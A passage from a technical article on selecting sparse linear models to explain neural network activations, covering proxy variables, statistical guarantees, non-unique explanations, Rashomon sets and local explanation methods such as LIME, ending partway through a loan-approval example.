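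### A proxy that beats the true inputs

Now add a third candidate, x₃, which equals AND except that 5% of its values, chosen at random, are flipped. It might be another neuron that tracks the same event imperfectly. Its covariance with AND is 0.169, and the variances are 0.188 for AND and 0.199 for x₃, so its R² is

0.169² / (0.188 × 0.199) ≈ 0.76.

This is higher than the 0.67 that x₁ and x₂ reach together. With a budget of one, exact search selects x₃. With a budget of two, it selects x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, for an R² of 0.79, so the pair that determines the target is never the certified answer.

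In the earlier example where y = x₁ + x₂, exact search avoided the noisy copy because the true pair fitted the target perfectly. Here the true pair leaves a third of the variance unexplained, and the proxy explains part of that third. A better solver doesn't help, because including the proxy lowers the loss. On its own, x₃ fits the target better than the true pair when no more than about 7% of values are flipped.

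Small budgets can favor proxies even without this much nonlinearity. In a simulation from *Best subset selection, persistence in high-dimensional statistical learning and optimization* (Greenshtein, 2006), the label is the sign of a signal plus noise, and the signal is one fifth of the sum of 25 predictors. The model can also use five noisy copies of the signal. Each true predictor accounts for 4% of the signal's variance and each copy for 10%. A copy is the better choice for a model limited to one predictor, but the true predictors are better for a model that can use 25.

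The amount of data also affects how much weight goes to the true predictors rather than the copies. Greenshtein fitted classifiers with a limit on the total absolute size of the coefficients, which substitutes for a budget and takes less computation, and chose the limit that worked best on new data. With 100 observations and 1,005 candidates, the 25 true predictors had a total weight of 0.01 and the five copies had 0.21. With 500 observations, the totals were 2.28 and 0.27.

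### The same rule on different inputs

Suppose x₂ is now +1 in 90% of cases. The target is still AND, and x₃ still has 5% of its values flipped. AND is always 0 when x₁ is −1, and it is now usually 1 when x₁ is +1, so the R² of x₁ alone rises from 0.33 to 0.82.

| Predictors | R² when x₂ is +1 half the time | R² when x₂ is +1 in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| x₂ | 0.33 | 0.09 |
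| x₃ | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.93 |

If the user requires an R² of 0.80, the smallest adequate model has three predictors on the balanced inputs and one on the skewed inputs. Skewing the inputs also changes the best single predictor from the proxy to x₁ and makes the true pair the best pair. For XOR, skewing x₂ in this way raises the R² of x₁ alone from zero to 0.64.

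The coefficients also change with the input distribution. With x₁ and x₂ as predictors, the best linear model is 0.25 + 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ on the balanced inputs and 0.25 + 0.45x₁ + 0.25x₂ on the skewed ones. Buja and colleagues show that, in general, the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of the predictors if and only if the average target at given predictor values is a nonlinear function of the predictors. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a misspecified model by this dependence. If one researcher studies a neuron on news articles and another studies it on computer code, they may therefore publish different formulas that are each correct for their own data.

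For this reason, Buja and colleagues treat a regression as a summary of a distribution, like an average, rather than an estimate of a true formula. They also point out that a linear summary tends to fit better over a narrow range of inputs. A high R² on a narrow set of texts is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is linear in general.

Nonlinearity also makes coefficients vary from sample to sample, even if the target has no noise, because each sample of inputs has a slightly different distribution and therefore a slightly different best line. Standard errors that assume a linear target can be too small or too large. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the usual standard error for the share of industrial property was 0.32. One that remains valid under nonlinearity was 0.59, which reduced the t-value from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the valid standard error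 was smaller than the usual one.

### Gaussian inputs

In one common model of a neuron, a linear approximation recovers the right predictors even when it fits badly. Suppose the neuron computes φ(t), where t = w·x + b is a weighted sum of its inputs and φ is a nonlinear function. If the inputs have a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(t), xⱼ) = Cov(t, xⱼ) × E[φ′(t)].

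The factor c = E[φ′(t)] is the average slope of φ, and it is the same for every input. These covariances determine the least-squares coefficients, so the best linear approximation to the neuron has coefficients cw. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses this to compute the best linear approximation to a network with one hidden layer from its weights, without sampling any inputs.

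If c is not zero, an input has a zero coefficient in the projection exactly when it has a zero weight in the neuron. The part of the loss that depends on the support is c² times what it would be if the target were t. So for every budget, the best support for the neuron is also the best support for the weighted sum inside it.

The ReLU function returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 or 0, so c is the probability that t is positive. If t averages zero, c is one half and the linear approximation has an R² of 0.73. The absolute value |t| has a slope of 1 for positive t and −1 for negative t. If t averages zero, these slopes cancel, so c is zero and the best linear model is empty.

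XOR and AND are discrete versions of these two cases. With inputs of ±1, AND equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and XOR equals 1 − ½|x₁ + x₂|. The Gaussian assumption matters, however. AND gives its two inputs equal weights inside the ReLU, but when x₂ was +1 in 90% of cases, the best linear coefficients were 0.45 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. With Gaussian inputs, the coefficients would have stayed equal, and changing the inputs' means or correlation would have changed only their common scale.

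A linear model with the right support can have a very low R². If the mean of t is one standard deviation below zero, a ReLU neuron is active on 16% of inputs and the R² of its best linear approximation is 0.37. At two standard deviations below zero, the neuron is active on about 2% of inputs and the R² is 0.09. The proxy x₃ is an example of the opposite case, a high R² with the wrong support. R² alone is therefore not a reliable test of whether a linear model uses the inputs a neuron depends on.

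In a network with one hidden layer, the projections of the neurons add up to the output's projection, so an input that affects two neurons in opposite directions can be missing from the output's projection. For example, when t averages zero, ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) each have a nonzero projection, but their sum, |t|, has none.

Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a small ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They modeled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. The linear approximation became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one barely changed and still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs at the end. But removing the four most important directions of the linear approximation from the images still reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, though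 people could still read the digits.

These results are encouraging for small networks with roughly Gaussian inputs. They apply less well when the predictors are neurons, because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative and is often exactly zero, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

### What selection can aim for

Many theorems about variable selection assume that a sparse linear formula generated the data, and they give how often a method recovers it. A nonlinear target has no such formula. Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, point out that we then can't call a selected model correct or incorrect. A method can at best find the candidate closest to the truth by some measure, so a theorem has to define "closest".

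In *Consistent selection via the Lasso for high dimensional approximating regression models*, Bunea (2008) aims to find the smallest set of predictors that has a linear combination within a given distance of the true function. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by "smallest adequate explanation". The lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, finds this set with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. The conditions for this result are strict. None of the set's coefficients can be too small, and its predictors must have almost no correlation with any others. With Bunea's example constant, these correlations can be at most 1/225 for a set of five predictors.

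The allowed distance also shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, which rules out targets with a fixed approximation error. For AND with only x₁ and x₂ as candidates, every linear model leaves at least a third of the variance unexplained, so with enough data no set qualifies.

van de Geer and colleagues avoid this problem by first replacing the target with its projection. The projection may have thousands of small coefficients, so they aim for a sparse approximation to it: the set that minimizes the squared error plus a charge for each predictor. The charge is higher when predictors are strongly correlated, and it usually falls in proportion to (log p)/n as the number of observations n grows. The set that counts as best can therefore grow with the sample, even if the network stays the same.

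*A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (Zhang, Liu and Yang, 2026) relaxes earlier conditions on correlation. It defines a subset's approximation error as the part of the target's mean that the subset cannot reproduce, divided by the noise variance. The method selects the subset with the lowest sum of squared error and a complexity penalty. The paper's bounds on prediction error hold for any target, linear or not, and compare the selected subset with the best trade-off between approximation error and complexity. Its guarantee of finding the right subset still requires the true model to be sparse and linear.

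The last two theories treat the inputs as fixed and the noise as the only source of uncertainty, which is a problem when applying them to activations. An activation that the predictors determine completely has no noise, so on fixed inputs nothing is left to estimate. All the uncertainty comes from which inputs the researcher sampled, and handling it requires a theory with random inputs.

### From the dataset to new data

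Greenshtein's theory treats the inputs as random and does not assume that the target is linear or that the best linear model is sparse. A selection method is persistent if, as the sample grows, the expected loss of the model it selects approaches the lowest expected loss of any model within the budget k. The number of candidates may grow as any fixed power of the number of observations n. Under certain conditions, best-subset selection is persistent if k grows more slowly than n/log n. Greenshtein and Ritov had earlier shown that this rate cannot be improved in general, because in some cases with k proportional to n/log n, no method is persistent.

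The proof counts the possible models. There are fewer than pᵏ supports of size k, and a fine enough grid of coefficients for each support adds a manageable number of options. The logarithm of the total is roughly proportional to k log n. The chance that a model's loss on the sample differs from its expected loss by more than a given margin falls exponentially with n. If k log n is small compared with n, this decrease outweighs the number of models, so all the sample losses are close to their expected values at once.

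As a rough example, there are 9.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 5 neurons from 16,384. Suppose each choice has fixed coefficients and a loss between 0 and 1 on every text. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 95% probability that the average losses over 10,000 texts are all within 0.05 of their expected values. With 1,000 texts, the margin is 0.15. For a single model chosen before seeing the data, 10,000 texts give a margin of 0.014, so searching through all the choices makes the guaranteed margin between three and four times as wide. Fitting the coefficients widens it further, though actual errors are often smaller than these worst-case bounds.

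This argument also shows where a certificate helps with new data. Call the margin t, and let g be the solver's optimality gap in units of loss:

1. The expected loss of the solver's model is at most its sample loss plus t.
2. Its sample loss is at most g above that of any other model within the budget, including the one that is best in expectation.
3. The sample loss of that best model is at most its expected loss plus t.

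The solver's model is therefore at most 2t + g worse on new data than the best model of its size. Zhang and colleagues also note that a solver's gap can enter statistical guarantees in this way. For a heuristic without a lower bound, g is unknown and the argument stops at the second step. With 10,000 texts, 2t is about 0.10, while a 1% gap on a loss of 0.40 is 0.004, so adding texts would improve this guarantee far more than running the solver longer.

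Greenshtein's n/log n rate holds for squared loss when the predictors and target are jointly Gaussian, but then the target's average is already linear in the predictors. Greenshtein could not prove the same rate for variables that are only bounded. The earlier work with Ritov allows k to grow more slowly than √(n/log n) if no predictor is too close to a linear combination of the others.

Persistence concerns only the loss, so a persistent method may keep selecting different sets of predictors that fit about equally well. It also assumes new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. In the AND example, a model chosen on balanced inputs could be a poor choice on skewed ones, however large the sample.

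### When best-subset selection overfits

Exact search finds the model that best fits the sample, including its noise. Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, describe an extreme case in which no predictor is related to the target, so every nonzero prediction is an error. Best-subset selection picks the support with the largest predictions because that support appears to explain the most, and it therefore selects the model that predicts worst among all least-squares models within the budget.

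Suppose that 16,384 independent predictors are unrelated to a target, and there are 1,000 observations. Five predictors chosen in advance would explain about 0.5% of the variance in the sample by chance. The five with the highest individual correlations would explain about 7%, and exact search would find five that explain at least as much. On new data, the five most correlated predictors would do about 7% worse than predicting the average.

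Statisticians describe this effect in terms of degrees of freedom, the effective number of parameters that a method fits. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) asks how many effective parameters the search itself adds. A fit with k predictors fixed in advance has k degrees of freedom. Best-subset selection also uses the data to choose the predictors, and *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) credits Tibshirani with a proof that, when the predictors are orthogonal, best-subset selection has more degrees of freedom than coefficients. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) report in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that the excess can be large.

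Hastie and colleagues based their simulations on those of Bertsimas and colleagues, in which best-subset selection had consistently predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection, a standard greedy method. They argued that the earlier tests had unrealistically little noise. The signal-to-noise ratio in those tests, which is the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the rest, ranged from about 2 to 10. The highest possible R² is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so it ranged from about 0.67 to 0.91. Hastie and colleagues consider even an R² of 0.5 rare in noisy observational data. On a wider range of problems, best-subset selection generally did better at high signal-to-noise ratios and the lasso at low ones. Forward stepwise selection predicted about as well as best-subset selection throughout, which weakens the case for exact search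 when prediction is the only goal.

*Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern mathematically for sparse linear targets with independent Gaussian predictors. It considers the ratio of each method's worst-case error in estimating the coefficients to the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve. For best-subset selection, this ratio grows without limit unless typical nonzero coefficients are large enough relative to the noise. The threshold is proportional to √log(p/k), so it rises with the number of candidates. When the signal is very weak, ridge regression is close to the best possible method, but it gives every predictor a nonzero coefficient, so it provides no short explanation.

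An activation can cause the same problem even if it has no noise. The nonlinear part of the target is uncorrelated with every predictor over the whole distribution, but Buja and colleagues note that this is generally not true in a sample. A search over many supports will find predictors that happen to correlate with the nonlinear part, much as it finds predictors that correlate with noise. For a ReLU neuron that is active on 2% of inputs, with an R² of 0.09, the linear part has about one-tenth the variance of the rest. This ratio is far below the range in which best-subset selection did well.

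Mazumder and colleagues recommend keeping the budget and adding a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. In simulations with 40 observations, 60 candidates and five true predictors, this method predicted about as well as the better of ridge regression and the lasso when noise was high. It also used fewer predictors than the lasso, whose best models had between 11 and 20 on average. When noise was low, the best penalty was close to zero and the method reduced to ordinary best-subset selection.

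A ridge penalty therefore has a statistical justification as well as a computational one. The support it favors may fit the dataset slightly worse but predict better on new inputs. The researcher can't tell from the solver's bounds whether it predicts better, and so has to measure the loss on data not used to choose the support, the coefficients or the strength of the penalty.

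## Whether the smallest explanation is the only one

When a solver certifies a support as optimal, another support may have the same loss, or a loss so close that it would have been the optimal one on a different sample.

Suppose neuron a explains half of a target's variance (R² = 0.50). Neuron b has a correlation of 0.99 with a and is related to the target only through a, so its R² is 0.99² × 0.50, or about 0.49. With a budget of one neuron, an exact solver selects a, because its loss is 0.50 and b's is about 0.51.

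This certificate ranks the two neurons on one sample and doesn't show that the ranking would hold on another. If the R² values above hold over the whole distribution and all the variables are Gaussian, b fits better than a in about 24% of samples of 100 texts and about 1% of samples of 1,000. In those samples, the solver would certify b instead, again with an optimality gap of zero.

*Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) points out that people throughout science fit sparse models to noisy data and then assume that the terms in them are reliable features. Whether those terms are reliable depends on how well other predictors can substitute for them.

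### When exact selection finds the true support

*Best subset selection is robust against design dependence* (Guo, Zhu and Fan, 2020) gives a condition under which exact selection recovers the true support. It assumes that the target is a linear function with s nonzero coefficients plus independent noise, and that the budget equals s. For each wrong support of size s, the paper takes the mean squared error of the best linear fit to the noiseless target and divides it by the number of wrong predictors in the support. The smallest result is the identifiability margin, τ.

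The condition is that

τ ≥ C σ² log(p) / n,

where σ is the noise level, p is the number of candidates, n is the number of observations and C is a constant. More candidates require a larger margin because more wrong supports have a chance to fit the noise. When the condition holds, the true support very probably has the lowest loss, and no other support of its size comes within a fixed fraction of the margin. A solver that stops slightly short of the optimum would therefore still return the true support.

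Guo and colleagues also show that the condition is nearly necessary. If every replacement for some true predictor loses less than a smaller multiple of σ² log(p)/n, exact selection probably picks a wrong support. The one exception is when the wrong predictors are nearly all highly correlated with one another.

In the two-neuron example, the margin between a and b is 0.50 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.01. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, but C must be more than 16. With 16,384 candidates and a noise variance of 0.50, the condition therefore requires more than about 7,800 texts. If the closest rival had a correlation of 0.9 with a instead of 0.99, this lower bound would be about 820. A researcher can't check the condition directly, because the margin depends on the true coefficients.

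The margin is unaffected by correlations that don't make a wrong support better at approximating the true one. Guo and colleagues give an example with 100 predictors, two of which are true. The other 98 are correlated with one another but not with the true pair. As their correlation approaches 1, an earlier condition for exact selection requires ever larger true coefficients, while the new condition does not change.

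The lasso needs a different condition. If we regress any wrong predictor on the true ones and reverse the sign of each coefficient whose true counterpart is negative, the sum of the coefficients must be below 1 in absolute value. The earlier example with y = x₁ + x₂ and a noisy copy x₃ violates this, because regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives two coefficients of 0.636, which add up to 1.27.

The violation matters because the lasso penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients. From a model with only x₁ and x₂, it can raise the coefficient of x₃ by a small amount and lower each of the others by 0.636 times that amount. This reduces the total size and barely changes the fit, so the lasso always includes x₃, however much data it has. Exact selection penalizes only the number of predictors. Either pair that contains x₃ leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, so with enough data exact selection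 picks the true pair.

Simulations by Guo and colleagues suggest the same, although they used a fast approximation to best-subset selection rather than an exact solver. The simulations had 1,000 candidate predictors, 50 of them true, and about 690 observations. In a test with noisy data and equally correlated predictors, the approximation found a reasonably high share of the true predictors while keeping false ones below 10% of its selections. The lasso found almost none of the true predictors under the same limit.

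The lasso can also succeed where exact selection fails. Guo and colleagues construct four predictors for which x₁ + x₂ is an exact multiple of x₃ − 0.71x₄. A target proportional to this sum has two perfect explanations of size two, so counting predictors does not favor either. The lasso selects {x₁, x₂} because that pair needs smaller coefficients, and a ridge penalty would break the tie in the same way. This selection is correct if x₁ and x₂, rather than x₃ and x₄, generated the target.

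In practice, nobody knows s. If the budget is larger than s, the search can't return exactly the true support, but it may return a set that contains it. Guo and colleagues show that the more the budget exceeds s, the stronger the signal must be to guarantee this.

This theory doesn't cover most activations, because they have no true sparse linear model and their nonlinear part isn't independent noise. Even a support that wins by a wide margin may contain a proxy created by nonlinearity, such as the noisy copy of AND.

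### How different two good fits can be

Another result limits how far apart the coefficients of two sparse models can be if both fit the same data well. It holds regardless of where the target came from.

Suppose each predictor has mean zero and unit length, and let μ be the largest absolute correlation between any two predictors. Let β and γ be two coefficient vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, whose predictions are both within distance ε of the target. Their difference, d = β − γ, has at most 2k nonzero entries.

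1. Both sets of predictions are within ε of the target, so they are within 2ε of each other: ‖Xd‖ ≤ 2ε.
2. Multiplying out ‖Xd‖² gives the sum of the squares dᵢ² plus the cross terms dᵢdⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). Each xᵢ·xⱼ is between −μ and μ, so ‖Xd‖² ≥ ‖d‖² − μ[(Σ|dᵢ|)² − ‖d‖²].
3. With at most 2k nonzero entries, (Σ|dᵢ|)² ≤ 2k‖d‖². Therefore ‖Xd‖² ≥ (1 − μ(2k − 1))‖d‖².
4. Combining this with the first step gives

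‖β − γ‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)),

provided that the denominator is positive.

Donoho and colleagues proved a version of this bound in which one model is the ideal representation of a signal and the other is fitted to a noisy copy of the signal.

With μ = 0.1 and k = 3, the denominator is 0.5, so the coefficients differ by at most √8 ε, or about 2.83ε. A predictor missing from one model has a coefficient of zero there, so any predictor with a coefficient above 2.83ε in one model must also be in the other.

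A larger residual raises this threshold. If the target is also centered and scaled to unit length, ε is √(1 − R²):

| R² of both models | ε | Coefficient that guarantees a place in both supports (μ = 0.1, k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.79 |

Three uncorrelated predictors that contribute equally have coefficients just below 0.58, so the bound guarantees all three only when R² is above 0.96. When R² is below about 0.86, no coefficient can reach the threshold, and the bound does not rule out two supports with no predictors in common.

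The bound guarantees nothing when predictors overlap strongly, even if the fit is good. Its denominator is positive only if μ is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for three predictors and 0.11 for five. A single pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99 rules out any budget above one, even if neither neuron is related to the target. Small samples can also raise μ through chance correlations. Among 16,384 unrelated Gaussian neurons, the largest correlation in a sample of 1,000 texts is typically about 0.18, which allows at most three predictors. With 10,000 texts it is about 0.06, which allows nine.

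*On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) replaces the denominator with a more precise quantity, the smallest singular value of any 2k columns, which measures how close those columns come to being linearly dependent. In one of the paper's examples, with 1,000 columns and 500 observations, the bound based on μ covers models with up to 11 predictors, while the new bound covers up to 250. However, calculating this value requires searching over all sets of 2k columns, and a near-duplicate pair makes it small too.

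For a nonlinear target, an easier improvement is to measure both distances from the target's linear projection instead of from the target itself. This works because the approximation error is the same for every linear model. If the loss is 0.40 and the approximation error is 0.33, ε falls from √0.40, or 0.63, to √0.07, or 0.26, and the threshold in the example falls from 1.79 to 0.75. As before, this needs more observations than predictors.

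Gribonval, Figueras i Ventura and Vandergheynst (2005), in *A Simple Test to Check the Optimality of Sparse Signal Approximations*, use the same idea in a test that a researcher can run after fitting a model with any algorithm. They take the inner product of the residual with every candidate predictor. Let r₁ be the largest of these in absolute value, and let r₂ₖ be the square root of the sum of the 2k largest squares. With the notation above, the model passes if

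r₁ + r₂ₖ < ½(1 − μ(2k − 1)) × (its smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value).

Any other model that fits at least as well with no more predictors must then have the same support. Suppose three predictors each have a coefficient of 0.45 and R² is about 0.6. With μ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If no inner product exceeds 0.03, the left-hand side is at most 0.03 + 0.03√6, or about 0.10, so the model passes. The bound based on the size of the residual would have required coefficients of 1.79. A model can pass this test with a large residual as long as none of the candidates can explain much of it.

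### Certified runners-up

When predictors overlap too much for these bounds, a solver can look for the competing supports directly. Prastakos, Behdin and Mazumder (2025), in *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming*, find the best supports in order because their privacy method chooses at random among them. After finding the best support S with k predictors, they solve the problem again with one more constraint on the on/off variables:

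Σ zᵢ ≤ k − ½, where the sum runs over the predictors in S.

The switches are whole numbers, so at least one predictor in S must be off. The solution is the second-best support, with its own certificate. Adding one such constraint for each support already found gives the third best, the fourth best and so on.

In the two-neuron example, forbidding a makes the solver return b, and the loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. In the earlier example with four uncorrelated predictors, forbidding {x₁, x₂} makes it return {x₁, x₃}, and the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45. To prove that the winner is unique, the solver can stop the second search as soon as the lower bound on the loss of all remaining supports exceeds the winner's loss.

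The runner-up often differs from the winner by only one unimportant predictor. Prastakos and colleagues' second method forces a bigger change by lowering the limit on the sum. A limit of k − 3 requires replacing at least three predictors, and a limit of zero gives the best support that shares no predictor with the winner. If five neurons detect French text well and five entirely different ones do almost as well, the information is redundant. A single certified set would not show this redundancy.

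### Sets of near-optimal models

A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, collect all the near-optimal supports of a sparse linear or logistic model in one branch-and-bound search. The search prunes a subproblem only when its lower bound exceeds the best loss found so far by more than the tolerance, and it saves every support it finds within that limit. When the search ends, the list is provably complete. If there are too many supports to store, the search can certify the best N instead.

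With a tolerance of 2%, the list in the two-neuron example contains both a and b. The supports on a much longer list may still share most of their neurons. Suppose four neurons have a loss of 0.402 and the best fifth neuron lowers it to 0.400. Adding any other neuron to the four gives a loss of at most 0.402, so a tolerance of 1% admits all 16,380 possible choices of the fifth, yet the first four neurons may be in every support on the list.

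Liu and Lodi therefore count how often each predictor appears across near-optimal supports. They tested this on a synthetic logistic problem with 1,000 observations, 1,000 predictors and a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring predictors. They saved the best 1,000 supports within 10% of the optimum. The most frequent predictors closely matched the true ones, except that predictor 599 appeared in place of predictor 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they are nearly interchangeable.

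These frequencies can mislead when predictors are substitutes. If half the supports contain a and the other half contain b, each has a frequency of 50%, even though every support contains one of them. Checking which predictors replace each other avoids this mistake. Excluding a neuron and solving again can also show that it is indispensable, without listing every near-optimal support. If the new lower bound is above the tolerance, all of those supports contain the neuron.

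Faster solvers make such repeated searches more practical. Liu and Lodi's solver processes many subproblems at once on a GPU. On the dataset of bank customers, it certified a linear model with 10 predictors in 52 seconds, while the earlier solver by Liu, Lodi and Shafiee took about an hour. Listing near-optimal supports takes longer than finding the best one, because a looser pruning rule leaves more subproblems to solve.

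Most exact work on Rashomon sets has concerned sparse decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and still have the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory and regularly recovers almost all of it. An approximate list can show that good alternatives exist, but it can't prove that there are no others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that find the extremes of a Rashomon set without listing its members.

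### Resampling the data

Runner-up searches and Rashomon sets describe one dataset. To see whether the solver would select the same neurons from different data, a researcher can draw texts at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, and then run the solver again. After perhaps a hundred repetitions, the share of runs in which the solver selects a neuron is a rough measure of that neuron's stability. If the predictors are activations at individual words, the researcher should still draw whole texts, because words from the same text are not independent.

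In the two-neuron example with 1,000 texts, neuron a would win in about 99% of fresh samples but, on average, in only about 94% of resampled ones, because resampling adds its own variation to that of the original sample. Resampling therefore makes the choice look somewhat less stable than it is.

Counting how often the whole support recurs exaggerates instability much more than counting neurons individually. Suppose each of five neurons has a close substitute and is selected instead of it in 75% of samples, independently of the others. All five then appear together in only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of samples, even though the explanation from every sample includes one neuron from each pair. Grouping highly correlated neurons before counting would show that the explanation is stable at the level of groups.

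An explanation can be stable under resampling and still use a proxy. Every new sample comes from the original sample, so we can't use resampling to predict what would happen on a different kind of text.

### Non-unique explanations of a network

A network can have more than one explanation even under stricter tests than regression. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

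Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies for explaining how a network computes XOR. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior, and then work out which logical operation each neuron in it performs. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

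XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so different mechanisms can easily agree on all of them. A larger task could rule out more candidates, but the network would also have more neurons to choose from, making a complete search impossible. The experiment does show that intervening on a network doesn't by itself guarantee a unique explanation.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behavior or helps people control it, or add stricter criteria until fewer remain. For sparse linear models, whether uniqueness is necessary depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to predict the target, b can replace a with a loss of one percentage point of R². But someone who wants to change the network's behavior by editing a neuron needs to know which of the two matters, and a list of near-optimal supports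 can only narrow down the candidates.

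## From fitting a model's outputs to explaining one prediction

A regression on a dataset summarizes a model's behavior over many inputs, but someone who has been refused a loan wants an explanation of a single output. The usual approach is to fit a sparse linear model to the network's outputs on inputs that resemble that person's application.

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to the words "Posting",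 "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

LIME limits the number of words in an explanation, so choosing them is a best-subset selection problem. Ribeiro and colleagues considered an exact solution intractable, so they used the lasso to select the words and then fitted the weights by least squares. Some recent methods still work this way. *LEMON* (2026), which explains models that combine several types of input, selects features with a variant of the lasso.

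Other researchers did search exactly, but for different kinds of explanation. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) builds up a linear model one coefficient change at a time and uses integer optimization to find the best sequence of changes. In the paper's example, the model for a child's age is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in standardized units. Introducing height first lowers the mean squared error from 2.04 to 1.13, while introducing weight first raises it to 4.74, because the negative coefficient on weight makes no sense without height. The model being explained is already linear, so the explanation has no approximation error.

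In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for the fewest features that would reverse a decision if they had typical values. They try all changes to one feature, then to two, and so on, so the first change that works is provably the smallest. If a typical credit history would be enough to reverse a refusal, the explanation is that one feature. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) search for a small set of features that determines a classifier's output with as little error as possible.

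*Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025) applies exact search to linear explanations, which also give each feature a weight. Their 2026 paper, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, extends the method to yes-or-no classifiers.

### Neighbors, anchoring and two kinds of error

Koriche and colleagues describe each input with d binary features. A feature is +1 if a statement such as "income is at least $65,000" is true and −1 if it is false. The model's output f is between −1 and +1, and a classifier outputs only −1 or +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, and its value for an input z is the weighted sum w·z. One feature is always +1, so its weight acts as a constant term. This weight also counts toward the budget k.

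To explain the output for an input x, the method samples neighbors z with probability

P(z) ∝ e^(−σ × number of features on which z and x differ).

This is the same as flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). The user chooses σ, which sets how local the explanation is. At σ = 0, each feature flips with probability 1/2, so all inputs are equally likely. At σ = 1, 27% of features flip on average, and at σ = 1.75, about 15% do.

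An explanation is anchored if w·x = f(x), meaning it gives exactly the model's output for the input it explains. SHAP, another popular method, already has this property, but it gives every feature a weight, and keeping only the k largest would break anchoring. Koriche and colleagues require both anchoring and a budget.

They measure an explanation's quality in two ways:

Fidelity error = E[¼(w·z − f(z))²]

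Relevance error = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x]

Fidelity error is the explanation's average loss over all neighbors. Relevance error measures how far the model's outputs differ from f(x) on only those neighbors to which the explanation assigns the same value as x. For a classifier, it is the probability that such a neighbor gets the opposite decision from x. If a bank tells an applicant that income and debt explain an approval, relevance error is usually the share of neighbors with the same answers on income and debt whom the model would refuse. Relevance error is closer than fidelity error to what the applicant wants to know.

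The word "usually" is needed because the contributions of different features can cancel. If two features both have a weight of 1 and the applicant has +1 on one and −1 on the other, flipping both leaves the sum unchanged. The explanation then treats the applicant the same as someone with the opposite answer on both.

### A loan example

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income, low debt and a long credit history. Our applicant meets all three conditions, so f(x) = +1. Let σ be ln 3, or about 1.1, so that each condition flips with probability ¼, and let the budget be two.

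The anchored explanation with the lowest fidelity error is ½ × income + ½ × debt. By symmetry, any other pair of conditions would give the same error.

| Neighbors | Share | Explanation's value | Model's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet both conditions | 9/16 | 1 | +1 for ¾ of them, −1 for ¼ | ¼ |
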